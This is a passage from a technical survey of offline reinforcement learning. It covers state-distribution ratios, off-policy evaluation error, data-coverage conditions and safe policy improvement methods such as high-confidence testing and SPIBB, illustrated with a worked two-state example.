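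The loss appears when someone uses the weights to estimate a return or a safety cost. If action $d$ carried a cost in the example, action ratios would give it a weight of 8 under the candidate $\pi$ instead of 72, and the estimated cost would be one ninth of the true cost. An algorithm that uses this estimate to enforce a cost limit can exceed the limit without detecting it.

To fix this, the researchers take the action ratios as given and then solve the flow equation for $w(s)$. The flow equation already determines $w(s)$, so they can add a convex penalty on it that turns the problem into a single convex minimisation without changing the solution. An extra network estimates the average inside the convex function, which reduces the bias from using single samples. The table gives the root mean squared error of the estimated returns for policies trained with the semi-gradient method.

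| Weights | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action ratio only | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With the recovered state ratio | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| IHOPE, an adversarial estimator | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

The full algorithm, CORSDICE, uses the recovered ratio to estimate costs and adjust the penalty on them. It stayed within the cost limit on all 38 tasks of a safety benchmark, while the constrained version of OptiDICE exceeded the limit on average in each of the three groups of tasks, by 47% to 78%. CORSDICE doesn't use the state ratio to weight the policy updates. More recent work by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization*, doesn't use the state ratio at all. It studies which divergence between action distributions works best, and averages over the logged states without reweighting them.

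### Penalising the shift in visited states

One can also keep the surrogate and subtract a penalty for how far the visited states have moved. The trust-region bounds do this indirectly, by assuming the largest shift that a given change in actions could cause. A bound that Islam, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Optimization in RL with Variance Regularization*, take from Touati and others (2020) uses the shift itself. In the present notation it is

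$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ge L_\mu(\pi)-\frac{2\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(d^\pi,d^\mu).$$

(They print it without the 2, but that version fails if $\pi$ moves from states where it gains $\varepsilon_\pi$ to states where it loses as much.)

For the candidate $\pi$, the total variation between the visitation distributions is 0.072, so the penalty is 2.0 and the bound allows a loss of 1.65. That is still more than $\pi$ could lose, but Achiam and colleagues' bound allowed 21.4. The tighter bound is more useful for smaller policy changes. For a mixture that follows $\pi$ for a share $\alpha$ of its decisions, the new bound is $0.37\alpha-2.02\alpha^2$. It certifies a gain of up to 0.017, which is half the best gain from any mixture and about 120 times what Kakade and Langford's bound could certify. Nearly all the looseness of the trust-region bounds in this example therefore comes from their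 worst-case assumptions about the visited states.

$\mathrm{TV}(d^\pi,d^\mu)$ is half the average of $|w(s)-1|$ over the log, so computing it requires the state ratio $w$. If we knew the ratio exactly, we could use the lemma directly and would not need a bound. The penalty is useful only if an upper limit on the shift is easier to establish than the ratio, or if the penalty makes the policy less sensitive to errors in the ratio.

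The algorithm of Islam, Sinha and colleagues aims at the second benefit. It estimates the state-action ratio with any existing method and penalises the variance of the weighted reward $w(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, because a few huge weights make a policy's estimated return unreliable. But this variance also depends on the rewards. In the example, it is 0.111 for $\mu$ and only 0.129 for the candidate $\pi$. The penalty barely reflects the harmful choice of action $d$, which has a ratio of 72 but a reward of zero. A penalty on the ratio alone, like those in AlgaeDICE and OptiDICE, would reflect the large ratio despite the zero reward.

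Islam, Teru and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift*, avoid ratios by fitting a density model to the states each policy visits and penalising the KL divergence between the two state distributions. Fitting the new policy's model requires recent states from a policy close to it. They collect these states by continuing to act in the environment, but a fixed log does not contain them.

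## What the data must cover, and how errors enter the guarantee

An estimate of how much $\pi$ improves on $\mu$ combines a ratio $\hat w$, a critic's expected advantages $\hat A(s,\pi)$ and an average over a finite number of logged states. Write $\Delta=J(\pi)-J(\mu)$ for the true improvement, $\hat\Delta$ for the estimate, and $\mathbb{E}_n$ for the average over the log, with later steps discounted. Replacing one estimated ingredient at a time by its true value splits the error exactly:

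$$\hat\Delta-\Delta=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\big[(\hat w-w)\,\hat A(s,\pi)\big]}_{\text{ratio error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[\hat A(s,\pi)-A^\mu(s,\pi)\big]}_{\text{critic error}}+\underbrace{(\mathbb{E}_n-\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu})\big[\hat w\,\hat A(s,\pi)\big]}_{\text{sampling error}}\Big).$$

The critic error is an average over $d^\pi$ because multiplying by the true ratio turns an average over the old policy's states into an average over the new policy's states.

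An error in the ratio matters in proportion to the estimated advantage in that state. In the two-state example with exact advantages, the predicted change is

$$0.496-0.126\,\hat w(s_1),$$

which is zero at $\hat w(s_1)=3.94$. The true ratio is 9, so any estimate below 3.94 turns the predicted harm into a predicted gain. An estimator that clips its weights at 3 would recommend $\pi$ however much data it had.

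The critic error depends on states and actions that may be rare in the log. If we use the earlier critic, which values action $d$ at 2.2, this error adds 1.25 to the predicted improvement. That critic also makes errors in the ratio harder to detect. Setting $\hat w(s_1)=1$ now changes the prediction by only 0.10, because the critic estimates the expected advantage in $s_1$ as 0.14 instead of $-1.40$.

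Sampling error can remove a state from the estimate. With 20 logged episodes, $s_1$ is absent with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. The estimate is then $+0.496$, even if the ratio and the advantages are exactly right. One visit to $s_1$ lowers it to $-0.071$, and two visits, the expected number, give the true value of $-0.638$. It takes 29 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing $s_1$ at least once, and 299 to have the same chance of seeing action $d$. A critic trained on a smaller log will often have to estimate the value of $d$ without any examples of it.

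### Making the errors multiply

A perfect critic for $\mu$ gives no protection against a wrong ratio, because the ratio error multiplies $A^\mu(s,\pi)$, which is generally not zero. The doubly robust estimator, which came up earlier as a saddle point, multiplies it by something that a perfect critic does make zero. For the return of $\pi$, it is

$$(1-\gamma)\hat J(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s_0,\pi)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\Big[\hat w(s)\,\rho(s,a)\big(r+\gamma\,\hat Q(s',\pi)-\hat Q(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

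With the true ratio, as noted earlier, the right-hand side equals $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$ for any $\hat Q$. Subtracting that version from the one with $\hat w$ leaves

$$(1-\gamma)\big(\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\Big[(\hat w-w)\,\rho\,\big(\mathcal{T}^\pi\hat Q-\hat Q\big)\Big].$$

The error in the ratio now multiplies the critic's Bellman error. Subtracting the average logged return, which estimates $J(\mu)$, gives the improvement. However, $\hat Q$ must approximate $Q^\pi$, so the method again needs an off-policy critic.

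Suppose $\hat w(s_1)$ is 7.2, which is 20% too low, and the critic overestimates the value of $d$, and this error propagates back to $s_0$. The true return is 0.424.

| Estimate of $J(\pi)$ | Critic values $d$ at 2.2 | Critic values $d$ at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critic alone | 1.850 | 0.554 |
| Reweighted rewards alone | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Doubly robust | 0.709 | 0.450 |

In both columns, the doubly robust estimate keeps 20% of the critic's error. It is the best of the three estimates when the critic is moderately wrong. When the critic is very bad, reweighting the rewards and ignoring the critic is better.

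Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, bound the mean squared error of the value estimate for a log of $T$ transitions. When the ratio is not too variable, the bound is of the order of the larger of $1/T$ and the product of the ratio's and critic's mean squared errors. Ignoring constants, the ratio and the critic can each be off by 0.1 with 10,000 transitions before the product of their errors matches the sampling error of 0.01. The theorem assumes that we know $\mu$'s action probabilities, that the action ratios are bounded, and that the ratio and critic estimates come from separate data.

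The sampling variance that remains is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\Big[w(s)^2\rho(s,a)^2\big(r+\gamma V^\pi(s')-Q^\pi(s,a)\big)^2\Big],$$

so large ratios amplify whatever is random in the rewards and transitions. Nothing is random there in the two-state example. With an exact critic, the estimate would be right even if the log never reached $s_1$, although such a log could not produce that critic.

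### Missing support and thin overlap

If $\pi$ sometimes takes an action that $\mu$ never takes, the log lacks *support* for that action, and no ratio exists. If $\mu$ takes the action only rarely, the ratio exists but is large, and the two policies have *thin overlap*. In their survey of trajectory ratios, Chen and colleagues warn against treating missing support as a severe case of thin overlap. Capping the weights can stabilize an estimate when overlap is thin, but it can't supply information about an action that isn't in the log.

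Suppose $\mu$ never chose $d$. The state ratio at $s_1$ would still be defined, because $\mu$ visits $s_1$, but the state-action ratio for $d$ would not, and the log would contain no evidence about the advantage of $d$. A missing action therefore appears in the decomposition as critic error, while a missing state makes the state ratio undefined.

Chen and colleagues claim that one such gap makes the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories *mutually singular*, meaning that some set of trajectories has probability 1 under $\pi$ and 0 under $\mu$. Their proof shows only that some set has positive probability under $\pi$ and zero under $\mu$, which is enough for the trajectory ratio not to exist. In the example, that set contains the 72% of $\pi$'s episodes that include $d$. The other 28% take $a$, or $b$ and then $c$, and $\mu$ produces those episodes too. The log is therefore still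 informative about them, whereas under mutual singularity it would contain no episodes that $\pi$ would produce.

Mehrabi and Wager illustrate thin overlap with a single-server queue with random arrivals. If the server is busy a share $\ell$ of the time, the long-run probability of $k$ customers is $(1-\ell)\ell^k$. A new policy that raises $\ell$ from 0.5 to 0.6 has a state ratio of $0.8\times1.2^k$, which has no upper limit. But very long queues are so rare under $\mu$ that the squared ratio averages only 1.14. If the new policy instead raises $\ell$ to 0.8, that average is infinite.

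Their remedy is to cap the estimated ratio in the doubly robust formula and raise the cap as the log grows. With an exact critic, the correction term averages to zero whatever the weights are, so capping introduces bias only to the extent that the critic is wrong. If the squared ratio has a finite average, the capped estimator converges as fast as it would with a bounded ratio. Otherwise it converges more slowly. With the ratio's tail from the busier queue, cutting the error to a tenth would take about 1,300 times as much data, compared with 100 times for a bounded ratio.

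Staying close to $\mu$ helps, but how much depends on how long the effects of an action last. For long-run averages, suppose that action ratios never exceed $e^{\zeta}$ and that each step shrinks the distance between any two state distributions to at most $e^{-1/t_0}$ times its previous value. Mehrabi and Wager prove that the usual rate is then achievable if $\zeta t_0<1$. For action ratios of at most 1.2, this means a $t_0$ below about 5.5 steps. When $\zeta t_0>1$, their slower rate matches a lower bound for this class of problems, so no estimator can improve on it in general.

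### Covering one policy or all of them

The usual measure of coverage is the *concentrability coefficient*, the largest state-action ratio:

$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^\mu(s,a)}.$$

*Single-policy concentrability* requires the coefficient to be finite for one policy, usually the best one. *All-policy concentrability* requires the same finite bound to hold for every policy. In the two-state example, the coefficient is 11.1 for the best policy, which chooses $b$ and then $c$, and 72 for the candidate $\pi$. The policy that always chooses $b$ and then $d$ has the largest value, 100, which is therefore the all-policy coefficient.

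Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, explain why the all-policy condition is stronger than necessary. If $\mu$ usually takes the better of two actions, the log has enough data to tell that this action is good, but the condition also requires plenty of data on the bad one. Hospital records seldom contain treatments that doctors expect to fail, and a learner does not need data on those treatments to find a good policy.

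They also show that the data must cover the state as well as the action. Several methods use a value estimate if $\mu$ takes the action often enough when it is in that state, even if the state hardly ever occurs. In a small MDP with a rare transition, more data at first made these methods fail more often, because the rare state began to appear in the log and the methods used values estimated from a few visits. With much more data, they failed less often again.

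When there are few states, coverage of the best policy is enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Rashidinejad and others (2021) with a sample size of order

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,H^2\,C^*}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps, $C^*$ the coefficient of the best policy and $\epsilon$ the tolerated loss relative to it. For the two-state example with $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about 9,000, before constants.

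The same survey adds that if $C^*$ is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the behaviour policy, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise calls consistent improvement impossible without a coverage bound. Both statements hold in the worst case but are too strong for a particular log. If $s_1$ had a third action worth 5 that $\mu$ never took, $C^*$ would be infinite, but we could still tell from the log that choosing $b$ and then $c$ beats $\mu$. In safe policy improvement, a log always covers the policy that produced it ($C_\mu=1$), so an algorithm can avoid doing worse than $\mu$ without further coverage, though it needs further coverage to find a better policy.

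### Why good coverage can be insufficient

With many states, a learner has to generalise, and how well it does so depends partly on what its function class can represent. *Realisability* means that the class contains the true value function. In supervised learning, realisability and well-spread data are enough to generalise well.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that any algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value over $H$ steps to within a constant error. This holds even when the action values of every policy are linear in $d$ known features and the data cover all directions of the feature space as evenly as possible. With 20 features and 10 steps, the bound is $10^{10}$ samples.

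The hard MDP has $d/2$ ordinary states at each step and one special state that the data never include. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by $\sqrt{d/2}$. Values are linear in the features, so the special state's value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times that of an ordinary state. One action in the ordinary states leads to the special state at the next step, so the value grows by this factor at every step back from the end. The rewards at the last step are $+1$ or $-1$, and the policy is worth 0 if their mean is zero and 1 if their mean is $(d/2)^{-H/2}$. The learner has to distinguish these two means by averaging sampled rewards.

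The data here cover the features well but miss special states that the policy passes through, so no ratio exists for those states. Because the features are evenly spread, looking at them alone would not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues also bound the error of repeated linear regression by a product with one factor per step. Each factor measures how far the features at the next step can exceed those in the data. If the factor is 1.1 at each of 50 steps, the product is about 117.

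Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result that missing states cannot explain. They compare the data with what any policy could reach at any single time step, a stricter version of all-policy concentrability, and the coefficient is at most 16. The learner even knows that the value function is one of two candidates. Yet any algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples to find a near-optimal policy, and the number of states $S$ can be as large as one likes. (Chen and colleagues list this theorem under insufficient coverage, which is the one thing it rules out as the cause.)

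In their construction, the first of two starting actions leads to a known reward. The second leads to a random member of a hidden subset of intermediate states, and from there to a prize with probability $\alpha$. In one case, half of the intermediate states are in the subset, $\alpha=1/4$, and the first action is better. In the other, a quarter of them are, $\alpha=1/2$, and the second action is better. The data include all the intermediate states equally often, and in both cases one eighth of the logged transitions from them lead to the prize, with the other outcomes also matching in frequency. To tell the cases apart, a learner has to find out which states belong to the subset, but when there are very many states, it rarely sees the same one twice.

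The states outside the subset cause the trouble, and no policy can reach them. Without them in the data, $\alpha$ would be easy to estimate. Foster and colleagues call this *over-coverage*. A log that comes from running policies can't contain unreachable states, but it can contain too many states that are unlikely at the step where they matter. For such data they prove a lower bound of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\;2^{C/32},\;2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\},$$

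where $C\ge64$ is the limit on the coefficient. At $C=64$ the middle term is only 4, so the theorem says little about well-covered problems of this kind. At $C=640$ it is about a million.

These theorems treat logged transitions as independent draws. *A Tutorial* (2025) credits Tkachuk and others with showing that the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and grows only polynomially with the horizon when the data come from running a policy, all policies are covered and every policy's values are realisable. An older approach assumes *Bellman completeness*, which requires that applying one Bellman update to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class. Adding a single function to a class can break this assumption.

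### Adding a class of ratios

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, need neither completeness nor coverage of all policies. Their method, PRO-RL, solves a regularised problem like OptiDICE's over a class of ratios and a class of value functions. It assumes that these classes contain the exact solution, and that the log covers the policy this solution describes. If $\hat w$ is the estimated state-action ratio and $w^*$ the exact one, the learned policy's average reward per discounted step falls short by at most

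$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu}\big[(\hat w-w^*)^2\big]}.$$

An accurate ratio is therefore enough for a good policy. The regulariser matters because it makes the ratio unique. In an example by Zhan and colleagues, two actions at the start are equally good if the policy acts well afterwards, but one leads to a state that the log does not cover. Without the regulariser, the objective is the same for both actions even with infinite data, so the learner may choose the one that leads to the uncovered state and then act badly there.

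The guarantee is polynomial but very weak in numbers. With a quadratic penalty, the sample size for coming within $\epsilon$ of the unregularised optimum is of order

$$\frac{C^6}{\epsilon^6(1-\gamma)^6},$$

if $C$ limits the ratios of both the regularised and the unregularised optimum. With $C=11$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about $10^{18}$. It also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate ratios, which is why it does not contradict Foster and colleagues. A ratio class for their problem would need a function for every possible hidden subset, and the logarithm of that number is roughly proportional to the number of states.

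A variant drops the assumption that the log covers a good policy. It caps the ratio at a chosen $B$, and its guarantee is relative to the best policy that respects the cap. In the two-state example, a cap of 20 excludes the harmful candidate, whose ratio reaches 72, and admits the best policy. If the log follows $d^\mu$, the behaviour policy has a ratio of 1 everywhere and satisfies any cap above 1. The exact solution of the capped problem is therefore at least as good as $\mu$, as is the exact solution of OptiDICE's problem. The theorem then implies safe policy improvement over $\mu$, with the estimation error as the slack $\zeta$. It still requires the two classes to contain the exact solution, which cannot be confirmed from any log.

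### Bounds instead of a single estimate

Where support is missing, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends reporting an interval for a policy's value. Suppose again that $\mu$ never takes $d$ and always takes $c$ in $s_1$, so that its return is 1.08. If $d$ ends the episode with an unknown reward $x$ between 0 and 2, the return of the candidate $\pi$ is

$$0.424+0.648\,x,$$

which lies anywhere between 0.424 and 1.72. More episodes from $\mu$ would never narrow this interval. The log does show what one would have to believe in order to prefer $\pi$, namely that $d$ is worth more than 1.01.

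Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, develop this approach for one-step decisions. They estimate the supported part of a policy's value by reweighting and bound the rest. Knowing only the range of possible outcomes gives wide bounds. To narrow them, they assume that the expected outcome of an action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between cases. If $\hat m(x_j)$ is the estimated outcome for a supported case $x_j$, the outcome for an unsupported case $x$ is then at least

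$$\max_j\big(\hat m(x_j)-L\,\mathrm{dist}(x,x_j)\big),$$

and the upper bound is analogous. They prove that these are the tightest bounds the assumption allows in the limit of unlimited data.

They tested the method on visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site chose the featured article at random. They kept only the visits consistent with a policy that showed some users a restricted set of articles, then evaluated policies with fewer restrictions. Between 4% and 17% of cases lacked support. A fitted model without bounds overestimated the click rate. With $L=1$, the intervals were 74% to 92% narrower than those based on the range of outcomes alone.

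The data can show that $L$ is too small, if supported outcomes vary faster than $L$ allows, but they can't show that $L$ is large enough for the unsupported cases. Khan and colleagues therefore advise starting from the decision and asking which values of $L$ would support it. One of the policies was guaranteed to reach a click rate of 4.5% if $L$ was at most 0.5, and someone who knows the site can judge whether that limit on $L$ is plausible. In a sequential problem, an unsupported action also leads to unknown next states, so the bounds would have to cover everything that might follow. Chen and colleagues list bounds for whole trajectories among the open problems.

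## Guarantees that hold with finite data

Safe policy improvement formally requires an algorithm to return a policy at most $\zeta$ worse than the baseline, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the logs it might receive. One way is to test a proposed policy and keep the baseline if the evidence for the new policy is too weak. Another is to depart from the baseline only where the log has plenty of data. The third, pessimism, is to choose the policy with the largest improvement over the baseline in the worst plausible case.

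### Testing a policy before using it

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use a fifth of the logged trajectories to choose one candidate policy and keep the rest for a single test. They multiply the return $R(\tau)$ of each test trajectory by all its action ratios:

$$X = R(\tau)\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The average of $X$ is an unbiased estimate of $J(\pi)$, and the algorithm uses it to compute a lower confidence bound on $J(\pi)$. If the bound reaches a chosen minimum, such as the baseline's return, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the baseline stays in use.

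The split matters because a valid test can pass any given bad policy with probability up to $\delta$. If an algorithm tests two bad policies on the same data and returns whichever passes, its error rate can be as high as $2\delta$, and a search through thousands of policies could easily find one that passes by luck. With separate test data, the algorithm tests only one policy. Testing $K$ policies at level $\delta/K$ each would also be valid, but it requires a finite list of policies, and Liu and colleagues note that such a list is infeasible in many important problems.

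Thomas and colleagues choose the candidate with the highest predicted return among those they predict will pass the test. With few trajectories, this search tends to find policies that look excellent on the training data but fail the test. They therefore restrict the search to mixtures of the initial policy and another policy, as in conservative policy iteration, and choose the proportions by cross-validation.

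Weighted returns are hard to bound because most are small and a few are enormous. The strictest of the three bounds in the paper cuts off every value above some $c$. Since the returns are scaled to be non-negative, this can only lower their average, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

$$\overline{\min(X,c)}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,s^2}{m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of test trajectories, the bar marks an average over them, and $s^2$ is the sample variance after the cut. The alternatives are a $t$-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, and a bootstrap, which resamples the data. Both give tighter bounds but rely on approximations, so Thomas and colleagues call them "semi-safe". On simulated heavy-tailed data, the strict bound had no errors in 100,000 trials, while the bootstrap's error rate was close to the permitted 5%.

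In the two-state example, the policy that chooses $b$ and $c$ with probability 0.9 each has a return of 1.558. The weighted return is 16.2 for each of the 9% of logged episodes that contain $b$ and then $c$, and at most 0.11 for the rest. For a typical log, the 95% lower bound reaches the baseline's return of 1.062 after about 1,130 test episodes with the strict inequality and about 230 with the $t$-test.

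Those numbers are for episodes with at most two decisions. If the squared action ratio averages 1.1 per step, the squared weight averages 6.7 after 20 steps and about 13,800 after 100, and the number of trajectories needed grows roughly in proportion. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof by Guo and others that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the horizon. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) mentions that a tight bound of this kind can take ten million trajectories.

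Shorter problems need less data. On mountain car, a standard control task, the strict bound allowed an improvement after 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation, and the bootstrap needed as few as 50. The algorithm wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on this task and never on a grid task or a simulation built from real marketing data. However, Thomas and colleagues estimate the baseline's return from data and then treat it as exact, so $\delta$ does not cover errors in that estimate.

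Repeated use weakens the guarantee. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) bounds the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds by $k\delta$, correcting the $2\delta$ in the original paper. At $\delta=0.05$, the bound for ten rounds is 50%.

### Comparing both policies in the same model

A test accepts or rejects the whole policy, even if the candidate is clearly better in some states and doubtful only in others. Petrik and colleagues address this by building a model of the environment from the log. They consider every transition model $\xi$ within a known error of it and solve

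$$\max_\pi\min_\xi\big(J_\xi(\pi)-J_\xi(\pi_{\text{base}})\big).$$

The baseline itself scores zero here, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true environment is among the models considered, that policy is at least as good as the baseline.

This method evaluates both policies under the same model $\xi$, which makes it less conservative than comparing the candidate's worst-case return with the baseline's best-case return. In one example, both policies pass through an uncertain state worth either $+10$ or $-10$, and the candidate also gains 1 in a state where the model is exact. The usual comparison rejects the candidate because its worst return is $-9$ and the baseline's best is $+10$, even though the candidate is better by exactly 1 in either model.

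The policy with the largest guaranteed improvement may have to choose actions at random. Petrik and colleagues describe a problem with two actions and two possible models, where each action gains 1 over the baseline in a different model and nothing in the other. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing each with probability 0.5 guarantees an expected gain of 0.5.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard because the same $\xi$ must apply to two policies at once. The practical algorithm assumes that the model is exact for the baseline's own actions, which fixes the baseline's return and leaves a problem that standard methods can solve quickly. This assumption is reasonable for a deterministic baseline with plenty of data. Laroche and colleagues object that if the baseline takes every action with some probability, the algorithm treats the whole model as exact and amounts to ordinary learning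 from the estimated model.

### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues use a simpler rule in their algorithm, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). It counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log and calls a pair *known* if its count exceeds a threshold $N_\wedge$. For every other pair, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability. The probability left over in each state goes to the best known action:

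$$\pi(a\mid s)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s) & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is not known},\\[2pt] \sum_{a'\text{ known}}\pi_{\text{base}}(a'\mid s) & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest } \hat Q(s,a) \text{ among known actions},\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

The algorithm computes $\hat Q$ for the current policy in the estimated model, applies the rule, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

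With 1,000 episodes in the two-state example and a threshold of 20, only $d$ is unknown, because it occurs only about ten times. SPIBB therefore always chooses $b$ in $s_0$ but keeps the 10% probability of $d$ in $s_1$, for a return of 1.62. With 100 episodes, $b$ occurs only about ten times, so it is unknown too, and SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged. A variant of SPIBB may lower the probability of an unknown action but never raise it. With 1,000 episodes, this variant would drop $d$ and find the best policy, which earns 1.8. Laroche and colleagues do not prove that the variant is safe, but it did better than the original in most of their experiments.

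For the original version, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the loss relative to the baseline is at most

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N_\wedge}}-\big(\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\text{base}})\big),\qquad L=\log\big(2^{|\mathcal S|}\cdot 2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/\delta\big),$$

where $V_{\max}$ limits the absolute return and $\hat J$ is the return in the estimated model. The square root limits the error in the estimated transition probabilities of a known pair. The factor $2^{|\mathcal S|}$ is there because the $L_1$ error depends on the worst set of next states, and $|\mathcal S|$ states have $2^{|\mathcal S|}$ subsets. A large estimated gain reduces the possible loss.

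### How many visits the guarantee requires

The main test problem of Laroche and colleagues is a grid of 25 states with four actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and a reward of 1 at the goal. With $\zeta=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and no credit for the estimated gain, the required count is

$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,L=1.28\times10^6\times25.6\approx 33\text{ million}$$

visits for each pair that the algorithm may change. The experiments used thresholds of 10 and 20. At 20, the theorem allows a loss of up to 128, minus the estimated gain, in a problem where the baseline earns 0.4 and the best policy earns 0.6.

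Even so, SPIBB worked well at these thresholds. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random logs for each setting and averaged the worst 1% of results. By this measure, SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline except with a low threshold on logs of ten trajectories. Ordinary learning from the estimated model sometimes produced very bad policies even from large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice. On random MDPs with a nearly optimal baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning was better on average and safer.

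The experiments therefore show that the rule is useful but do not test the guarantee. The same is true of the version of Thomas and colleagues' method in this comparison, which did best with $\delta=0.9$, a nominal confidence of only 10%.

In the two-state example, SPIBB's theorem requires about 220,000 visits to $b$ for $\zeta=0.1$, even after crediting the estimated gain of 0.558. Collecting those visits takes 2.2 million episodes, whereas the importance-sampling test needed about 1,130 episodes and allowed no slack. However, SPIBB's requirement grows only with the square of $1/(1-\gamma)$ if $V_{\max}$ stays fixed, so it compares much better with the importance-sampling test over long horizons.

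*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the count without changing the algorithm. Its proof replaces a transition with many possible next states by a chain of two-way choices. At each choice, the process either moves to a particular next state or continues to the next choice, so $2^{|\mathcal S|}$ becomes $2^2$. The chain adds states, but the count now depends on the number of states only through its logarithm. The paper also gives a version based on the beta distribution, which bounds the error in a two-way probability more tightly.

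The table applies these bounds, in the form that Engelen and colleagues restate, to the grid's settings and to a problem with 1,000 states. (Engelen and colleagues print $\zeta$ where the count needs $\zeta^2$.)

| Visits required per pair | 25 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB bound | 33 million | 903 million |
| Two-way choices | 18 million | 28 million |
| Two-way choices with the beta distribution | 13 million | 22 million |

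The improvement is large for the bigger problem and modest for the grid. Most of the remaining count comes from the factor of 1.28 million in front of the logarithm, which depends on $\zeta$, $\gamma$ and $V_{\max}$, so a better treatment of the number of states cannot reduce it.

### A soft limit and its missing proof

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt, since one more visit can turn a fixed action into a free one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) instead lets the policy change everywhere, within a budget for each state:

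$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon.$$

The error $e(s,a)$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits, so changing the probability of a rare action uses more of the budget.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) found in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that the safety proof for these algorithms depends on a false assumption. The proof requires that, after any state-action pair, the expected error at the next pair is at most $\kappa$ times the current error, for some $\kappa<1/\gamma$. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to one of $n$ final states with equal probability. Each final state has on average $1/n$ as many visits as the first state, so the average error at the final states is at least $\sqrt n$ times as large. At $\gamma=0.95$, two final states are enough to violate the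 assumption.

This example refutes the proof but doesn't show a policy causing harm, because with one action only one policy is possible. Scholl and colleagues restore the guarantee by also requiring the new policy to be advantageous, meaning that its expected advantage over the baseline in the estimated model is non-negative in every state. The classical policy improvement theorem uses the same condition. In their experiments, the SPIBB method that performed best was a heuristic without a guarantee, and the provably safe methods needed huge amounts of data before their bounds became useful.

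SPIBB also needs the baseline's action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* proves safety bounds for finite MDPs when the algorithm estimates these probabilities from the log. SPIBB with an estimated policy was among the methods that often failed to find the best policy in Liu and colleagues' rare-transition example. This does not contradict the bounds, because a policy can fall short of the best one without being worse than the baseline.

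### Shared parameters and shields

Engelen and colleagues reduce the data requirement by using known structure. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square even though its value is unknown. Their version of SPIBB pools the counts of all state-action pairs whose transition probabilities follow the same formula. If all 100 pairs in a 25-state grid shared one formula, 33 million visits in total would meet the requirement, instead of 33 million visits to each pair.

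Engelen and colleagues also remove some actions before looking at the data. They compute each action's value twice, once assuming every random outcome is the best possible for the agent and once assuming it is the worst. If an action's best case is worse than another action's worst case, an optimal policy never needs it. In the two-state example, where the rewards are known, this rule removes $d$ without any logged episodes. They report that pooling and pruning together increase data efficiency by several orders of magnitude with the same guarantee. The gain depends on knowing which probabilities are equal, and pooling pairs that differ would invalidate the bound.

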